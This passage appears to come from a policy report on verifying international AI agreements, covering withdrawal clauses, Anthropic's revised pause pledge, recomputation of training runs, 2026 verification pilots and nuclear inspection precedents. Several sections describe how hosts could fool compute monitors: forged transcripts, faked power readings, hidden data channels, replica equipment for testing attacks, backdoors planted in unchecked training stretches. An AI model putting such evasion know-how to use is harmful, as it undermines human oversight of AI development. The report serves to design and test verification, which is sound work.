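Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief under a deal that took effect in 2016. The United States, which was not the party under inspection, withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, writes that this substantially weakened the deal, though other countries continued to support it. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The now-defunct deal had capped enrichment at 3.67 percent.

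A host that opened its data centres in exchange for access to advanced chips would face the same risk. If the other government stopped the chip sales, the host would have little reason to keep admitting inspectors.

Since the attacks of June 2025, Iran has kept inspectors out of the damaged nuclear sites without leaving the NPT. In November 2026 it told the IAEA that talks on inspections could not go ahead under the threat of further attacks, but affirmed its "firm commitment" to resume them when conditions allowed (Los Angeles Times, *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). On 12 November Iran's Assembly of Experts, a body of senior clerics, urged the country's leaders to consider leaving the treaty (The Insider, *AP*, in Russian).

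Because Iran is still a member, the IAEA's Board was able to refer it to the Security Council in September for failing to comply, but the referral did not establish where the uranium was.

Russia also stopped inspections under New START without withdrawing from the treaty. New START limited the long-range nuclear weapons of Russia and the United States and let each country inspect the other's bases. Inspections paused in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022, before they had resumed, Russia declared its sites temporarily exempt. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, although the government said it would keep to the limits on warheads and launchers. The treaty required three months' notice of withdrawal but had no procedure for suspension, so Russia could stop inspections without giving that notice. The United States then had to judge Russian compliance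 from satellites and other intelligence.

An AI agreement could close this gap by treating a refusal of access as a withdrawal after a set time, perhaps 30 days. The host could still keep inspectors out, but it would then face the consequences of withdrawing.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of dangerous capability. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this pledge, which many people took to be binding, always had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. From the policy's second version on, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a threshold without equivalent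 safeguards.

Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect. The company argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund also report that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because reaching one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

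The new version still commits Anthropic to delaying its work in two situations, both involving models that could greatly speed up AI research. If Anthropic clearly has the lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained or it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until it has at least matched their precautions.

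Both conditions depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. Verification could supply some of that information. A company that can check what its rivals are doing can risk making a conditional promise, and outsiders could check whether the condition had been met.

Anthropic can change the policy without advance notice. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Anthropic (2026) lists three further versions between 2 April and 26 May, one of which clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

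Some observers saw the February revision as a broken promise. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, but came to think that admitting the constraint was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep. They note that Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, but worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own.

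On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company can evidently pause without having promised to. But for a competitor deciding whether to slow down too, a pause that Anthropic can end when it chooses is less useful than a commitment with known conditions and a notice period.

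### The withdrawal clause in MIRI's draft treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues makes leaving much harder. As in the NPT, a state may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must help the other members confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. All its monitored chip clusters and equipment for making advanced chips must be either moved abroad to a place the treaty's Executive Council approves or permanently disabled.

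Notice of withdrawal alone would not be enough, because a country that left with 100,000 working chips could exceed the draft's low training limit within hours. A country that withdraws also remains subject to what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which can include sabotage and military strikes if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligent AI.

The authors found no precedent for the duty to give up equipment and acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea. They therefore mention stronger options that parties could add. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. Parties could also build important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty.

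A voluntary scheme could hardly require hosts to surrender their chips when they leave. Joining would then be far riskier than staying out, and the hosts most worried about their security would be the most likely to refuse.

### Comparing the remedies

Bunn and Timerbaev describe several proposals, made after North Korea's withdrawal, for making it harder to leave the NPT. A panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General wanted any notice of withdrawal to trigger an immediate check on whether the state had complied with the treaty. The European Union argued that nuclear equipment acquired for peaceful purposes should stay under safeguards after a state left, and that equipment from abroad should be frozen, then dismantled or returned. Japan wanted suppliers to secure a right to demand their equipment back. The treaty's 2005 review conference failed to agree on any of these proposals.

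Most of these ideas have an equivalent for AI computing:

| Remedy | What it would add | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Time to respond while inspections continue | The host expels the inspectors first |
| Stated reasons | Help in telling ordinary exits from suspicious ones | The reasons are false or impossible to check |
| Final inspection | An up-to-date chip count and a record of recent training runs | It misses copied models and undeclared sites |
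| Continued chip tracking | A current estimate of what the host could train | The host disables the tracking |
| Loss of benefits | A cost to leaving | The host values its freedom more, or has already lost the benefits |

The first three place little burden on an honest host. A final inspection would be especially useful when a host removes a single site, because the verifier could record the chips' serial numbers and work out how much the closed sites' capacity had grown. It could also record the compute already used to train each model there, which would show how much more compute a copy of that model would need to exceed a limit.

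Continued tracking is more demanding for the host because it lasts after the host has left the scheme. A chip manufacturer could make tracking a condition of sale, so that the duty comes from the purchase contract rather than the scheme. This would work only for chips that support tracking, and a government determined to break the rules could ignore the contract. A host can lose benefits by withdrawing only if the scheme provides some. The strongest candidate is access to advanced chips, but this would matter less to a country that makes its own.

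The terms could also depend on the number of chips. A site with 2,000 chips would need about 20 years to complete the run in the first illustration, so a host could reasonably withdraw it from verification with a week's notice. For a site with 100,000 chips, the verifier would want the full 90 days' notice, with inspectors present throughout.

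## Whether practice at open sites prepares verifiers for closed ones

Inspectors keep what they learned at a site even if the host later withdraws it from the scheme. Gradualists therefore expect a verifier who has spent a few years checking commercial data centres to do better work if a government ever opens a sensitive one. Direct evidence is scarce, because no outside party is publicly known to have verified a frontier training run at any kind of site. The available evidence comes from research on recomputation, a few small pilots and the history of nuclear inspection.

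### What a verifier of training runs has to learn

Counting chips and reading logs resemble ordinary auditing, though inspectors need to know what a normal log looks like. Chips fail often in a large cluster, so a log that shows no interruptions during a two-month run would be more suspicious than one that shows dozens.

Inspectors also have to match power and network records to the declared run. During training, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate, exchange results and adjust the weights together, which produces a regular pattern in both records. Software may help inspectors read this pattern. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, cites a demonstration in which an AI model used data on power, temperature and chip activity to assess whether a machine was training a model and how large that model was.

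The hardest skill is telling an error from a false statement. When a check fails, the host may have cheated, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory, or the verifier's own software may have misjudged an unusual case. Cankaya warns that a host can blame its cheating on malfunctions if the verifier excuses every mismatch, but that an agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation. He wants tests to identify the usual false alarms before anyone relies on the system. The two sides would also agree in advance how much more the host must disclose at each stage of an investigation.

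### Recomputation step by step

The idea of enforcing rules on AI training through recomputation goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). The paper adapted proof-of-learning, a method other researchers published in 2021 for showing that someone had trained a model.

Under Shavit's proposal, software built into each chip would occasionally record a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, settings and intermediate copies of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random and ask for the transcript that explained each snapshot. They would check that retraining from the transcript led to that snapshot, and that no other valid transcript could have done so. Governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Establishing what the chips had done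 would let the verifier show that no forbidden run had taken place.

Shavit presented the verification design as high-level, with unsolved problems. By then, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features the design needs.

A verifier could apply the same idea to existing chips by relying on the host's saved copies. The run declared at site A in the earlier example used 30,000 chips for 60 days. If it consisted of 100,000 training steps, each step took about 52 seconds. In each step, the chips process one batch of data and adjust the weights once.

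1. Commitment: before training, the host sends the verifier hashes of the starting weights, the training code and the order of the data. It saves the complete state of the run every 100 steps and sends a hash of each copy, but keeps the copies.
2. Selection: after the run, the verifier draws some of the 1,000 stretches between saved copies at random. The host can no longer change a copy without changing its hash.
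3. Rerun: the host delivers the copy from the start of each chosen stretch, with the code and data, to machines that both sides trust. The machines check these files against the hashes and repeat the 100 steps.
4. Comparison: the machines compare their result with the host's next saved copy and report whether the two match.

If 5 percent of the stretches were false, 59 random checks would very probably include at least one of them, by the earlier sampling formula. Rerunning 59 stretches would take about 2.5 million chip-hours, or 5.9 percent of the original run, and would occupy 1,000 trusted chips for about 106 days. Saving the state every 10 steps would shorten each stretch, so 59 checks would take less than 11 days, but the host would have to store 10,000 copies instead of 1,000. For a model with 500 billion weights, the copies would take up 10,000 terabytes at one terabyte each, not counting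 the other numbers needed to resume training.

Scher and Thiergart think partial reruns could verify practically every property of a training run, including the model's design and data. A dishonest host might try to prepare a transcript that reruns correctly but misdescribes how it made the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes two defences. First, the developer commits beforehand to the random number that determines the order of the data, so it cannot choose a convenient order later. Second, because a model temporarily fits recent training data unusually well, the verifier can check a saved copy for this effect. If the effect is missing for data the model supposedly just processed, the transcript is probably false. In experiments, the procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including every known attack on proof-of-learning.

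Baker and colleagues suggest changing part of the declared work, such as the data or the training method, and checking that the result changes as expected. This could help expose a meaningless calculation that the host presented as training.

Random reruns are better for checking limits on compute than for checking rules about what a model has learned. One false stretch out of 1,000 is 0.1 percent of the run, too little to hide much extra compute. But a few doctored training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. If the host doctored only one stretch, checking 59 of the 1,000 at random would have about a 6 percent chance of finding it.

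### Why honest reruns can disagree

A verifier cannot retrain the model from scratch and expect the same weights. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two runs with different random starting weights produce different results even if both follow the same procedure correctly. Short stretches of training are much easier to repeat from a recorded starting point, but the results can still differ slightly between machines because computers round numbers.

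A computer that keeps three significant digits can get different totals for 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it starts on the left, each addition rounds back to 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. AI chips split long sums among thousands of small processors, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that the resulting rounding differences can accumulate over a training run until the final weights and the model's behaviour differ. *OVIG* (2026) lists other causes, including how work is scheduled and the mixing of numbers stored at different precisions.

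The verifier could accept results that match within some margin. Too wide a margin would let a dishonest host hide small changes, while too narrow a margin would reject honest runs. The right margin depends on the chips and software, so the verifier has to measure how much honest reruns differ.

Another option is to make every machine calculate in the same order. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn did this for a model with 1.6 billion weights, which they trained for about a month on 48 H100 chips. They fixed the order of the data and the sums, made all machines treat very small numbers alike, and generated random numbers in a way that does not depend on the hardware. Anyone can now repeat a training step on an ordinary computer and get a result that is identical to the last bit. The team published a hash for every step, a copy of the model saved every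 100 steps, and all the training data.

This precision made training much slower. On all 48 chips, standard software processed 5.2 times as many words and word fragments per second, and computing a hash at every step cut the reproducible version's speed by another 22 percent. If site A's 60-day run took five times as long, it would last 300 days, which no leading developer would accept. Donaghy and colleagues expect to nearly eliminate the slowdown from hashing, but most of the total slowdown has other causes. Their run was also small, using about 4 × 10^21 FLOP by the rule of thumb for training compute, or roughly one sixteen-thousandth of site A's run.

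The host could instead work at full speed and record what the verifier needs to reproduce the rounding. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya shows that this is possible for inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests. The record covers the type of chip, the exact weights, the software, how the host divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. A verifier can then imitate the original chip's rounding in software, without owning the same chip. The method requires Nvidia chips and excludes certain operations that add numbers in an unpredictable order. It has not yet been shown to work as efficiently for training.

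### The pilots of 2026

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot recomputation system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Network taps copy the traffic, and DiFR runs the answers back through the declared model to check that this model could have produced them, allowing for small rounding differences. DiFR checks inference, so engineers will learn about taps, hashes and trusted machines, but less about rerunning training. No results from the pilot appear to be public.

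Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes tests of a supporting tool, secure erasure, which fills a machine's memory with random data. Based on tests with H200 hardware, Amodo estimates that wiping the working memory of one unit of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, and that wiping its disks as well could take more than 24 hours. One test disk, advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second, slowed to less than 200 after about the first 12 gigabytes. The whole machine has to be wiped at once, because a cheating host could otherwise move hidden data from one disk to another. Amodo also corrected its original wipe times, which had left out part of a security requirement. Inspectors planning a visit to a closed site would need to know about the slow disks, and they can learn this from tests on civilian hardware.

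Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a larger test of whether such systems withstand attack. Lucid, a startup, is adding monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100 chips each at a government-funded research institute. The equipment is supposed to verify where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they have loaded. The institute controls the attacks and sets the test plan without showing it to Lucid first. Its red team will try to defeat the system by faking power readings, forging the chips' signed reports, sending data through hidden channels and tampering with the equipment.

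Lucid's targets for the 18-month project are to estimate computation from power use to within 10 percent of H100 benchmarks, detect when someone moves the chips or sends more network traffic than allowed, and fix all serious security flaws that the testers find. The two sides agreed to publish the results, including failures, but Lucid's announcement describes only the plan. Lucid acknowledges that nobody has solved the problem of scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips and that the system cannot verify undeclared computing.

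A 10 percent error would matter at a large site. If all 40,000 chips at site A ran at 40 percent of peak speed for 90 days, they would perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Ten percent of that is 1.2 × 10^25, enough for a training run above the European threshold.

Cankaya's system exists only as a design. Its network taps would send the verifier hashes of all traffic leaving a group of AI servers, while the host kept the traffic. The verifier would later choose some hashes, and the host would deliver the matching data to a sealed room in its own data centre. Three separate computers, one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party, would repeat the work and release a result only if they agreed. Cankaya wants evidence about every individual task because he thinks a figure for total training compute reveals too little about what a host is doing. This may be more than a scheme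 needs if it only has to account for compute.

The design is easier to apply to inference than to training. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would initially cost less than 0.01 percent of the price of the data centre. Training depends on far heavier traffic between chips inside the building, so the verifier would have to tap the faster connections that carry it or treat the whole training cluster as one sealed unit.

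Few people have any experience with this work. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya writes that about 40 people attended an early workshop on AI treaty verification in Berkeley, and describes the development of demonstrations as still in its infancy. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that a May 2026 workshop on a broader range of methods drew more than 100 researchers and engineers. But Lucid reports that Amodo's own review of the field found that adversarial testing of recomputation had not begun and that work on securing the trusted machines was behind schedule.

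### What nuclear inspectors learned from practice

Amodo names the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a model for this work. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. In August 1988 Soviet scientists took measurements at a test in Nevada, and in September Americans did the same at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan. One method measured how fast the shock wave crushed a cable buried near the explosive, which indicated the size of the explosion. The experiment helped the two governments complete new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December.

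This is the clearest case of practice leading to verification at sensitive sites, but the two countries practised at the very sites the treaty covered, so they did not have to apply lessons from easier sites to harder ones. The new rules were also little used, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last test in October 1990 and the United States stopped testing in 1992.

The Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which ran from 1980 to 1983, dealt with plants that enrich uranium in gas centrifuges. Inspectors needed to confirm that a plant was not making weapons-grade uranium, while its owners wanted to hide the design of the centrifuges. Six countries with an interest in the technology worked with the IAEA and Euratom on a compromise that let inspectors enter the centrifuge halls a limited number of times at short notice. The inspections at Portsmouth, Ohio, followed this approach.

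Such experience was also useful in Iran, a less cooperative country, where the IAEA made unannounced inspections at the Natanz enrichment plant from 2007. But inspectors had not discovered Natanz through their work at declared plants; an exiled Iranian opposition group made the site public in 2002.

The United Kingdom and Norway began practising how to verify warhead dismantlement in 2007. In one exercise, Norwegians played a host country with nuclear weapons and British experts played inspectors from a country without them. The mock weapon contained radioactive cobalt instead of bomb material. The teams learned how to follow an object through a guarded building and jointly built a detector that showed only whether a measurement passed. No state has since used these procedures under a treaty to let foreign inspectors verify the dismantlement of a real warhead.

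Even a simple instrument that both sides trust is hard to make. Cankaya describes American systems that examined radiation from a warhead and gave inspectors only a yes-or-no answer. He also reports that three decades of attempts to build jointly trusted electronics succeeded only for extremely simple devices. Recomputing AI training requires some of the most complex chips, so his design uses separate computers for each side.

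The IAEA's work in the United States shows how hard it is to measure what inspectors learn from practice. *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US* describes a database of inspections, approved inspectors and schedules. A count of more than 700 inspections does not show whether inspectors became better at finding errors. More than a decade of inspections at commercial plants may have made it easier for the United States to open some material at Y-12 and Hanford to inspection in the 1990s, but the end of the Cold War also contributed.

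### Which skills are likely to carry over

| Skill | What a verifier can learn at an open site | What may be different at a closed site |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How to draw samples, read serial numbers and keep seals intact | The host may cover equipment or refuse access to some rooms |
| Using instruments | How meters and taps fail, and how often they need repair | The host may allow only simpler instruments |
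| Judging mismatches | How often honest errors occur with known chips and software | Other hardware may produce errors at a different rate |
| Recomputing samples | How to commit, select, rerun and compare | The model, code or data may be classified |
| Questioning the host | Which records settle common discrepancies | The host may delay, refuse or cite secrecy |
| Finding undeclared sites | Very little | The verifier does not know where to look |

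Experience at open sites can help a verifier detect cheating at closed ones, but it can also mislead if the hardware differs. Suppose that 1 percent of honest reruns at open sites fail for technical reasons. If the verifier then finds 30 failures in 1,000 reruns at a closed site, where it expected about 10, it has good reason to suspect cheating. But if the closed site uses unfamiliar chips whose honest failure rate is 3 percent, the verifier should expect 30 failures. Its experience could therefore be much less useful when a host builds its own chips for military use. The verifier would have to measure the error rate again, on hardware the host may not want to lend.

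Even if recomputation has worked smoothly with commercial models and the verifier knows how to rerun a sample, the host of a classified site may never agree to hand over a classified model. Experience with managed access and outside power measurements would probably be more useful at such sites.

Practice at open sites also teaches the host what inspectors examine, which excuses they accept and how large a discrepancy they ignore. The host can use this knowledge at the closed sites. Cankaya notes that an attacker could build a replica of the verification equipment and test attacks on it in secret. Verifiers can reduce this advantage by varying their checks and keeping records to examine later with newer software. Keeping the whole method secret would be difficult because the host has to approve the equipment.

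Work at declared sites contributes least to finding undeclared ones. Engineers who have spent years examining racks may recognise a hidden data centre once they are inside it, but that experience does not help them find it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a proposal for monitoring the traffic of AI clusters, explicitly excludes undeclared computing from its scope.

### A fair test for a pilot

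Practice with only honest declarations cannot show whether a verifier would catch a lie. An organiser could ask the host to plant false statements and give a sealed list of them to a third party. Some could be simple, such as a missing rack. Others should resemble what a determined host might do, such as labelling a training run as customer work or exaggerating how long a job took. The verifier should not know how many false statements there are, or whether a particular round contains any.

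The test would also need honest faults, such as a crashed job, a wrong clock or a replaced chip missing from the register. Otherwise, a verifier could get a perfect score by calling every discrepancy a lie. With these faults included, the organiser could report how many lies the verifier caught and how many honest declarations it wrongly rejected.

Measuring detection and false-alarm rates reliably takes many trials. If the verifier caught all 10 planted lies of one kind, the organiser could be 95 percent confident only that its detection rate for such lies was at least 74 percent. Catching 30 out of 30 would raise that figure to about 90 percent. The verifier would have to examine 299 honest declarations without rejecting any before the organiser could be equally confident that its false-alarm rate was below 1 percent. Lucid's published targets include neither a detection rate for false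 declarations nor a false-alarm rate, though the red team could measure both.

A test of whether practice transfers should include a second site with different chips, software and staff. The verifier would develop its methods at the first site and use them unchanged at the second. The second host would behave as if its site were sensitive, covering equipment, refusing some requests and answering others late. Because the work was actually commercial, the host could open all its records afterwards, and the organiser could see which of the verifier's conclusions had been wrong. At a real military site, people outside the host's government might never learn of those errors. If the verifier performed much worse at the second site than at the first, that would be a reason not to rely on civilian experience at closed sites.

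At least one trial should involve a full-scale training run. If each chip fails on average once every five years, Lucid's 16 chips would have a failure about every four months, while the 40,000 at site A would have about 22 a day. A verifier who had investigated each failure by hand at the small site would need a different procedure at the large one. A developer could hardly repeat a frontier run just for practice, so the trial would have to use a run that was already planned. The developer could add false entries to a separate copy of the records without disturbing the training.

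The organiser should publish failures as well as successes, under rules that the verifier and host accept before the trial, as Lucid and its partner have done. Otherwise a government deciding whether to open a sensitive site would have only the verifier's own account of its skill. The organiser might have to withhold details of a security flaw until engineers have fixed it, but could publish the detection and false-alarm rates at once.
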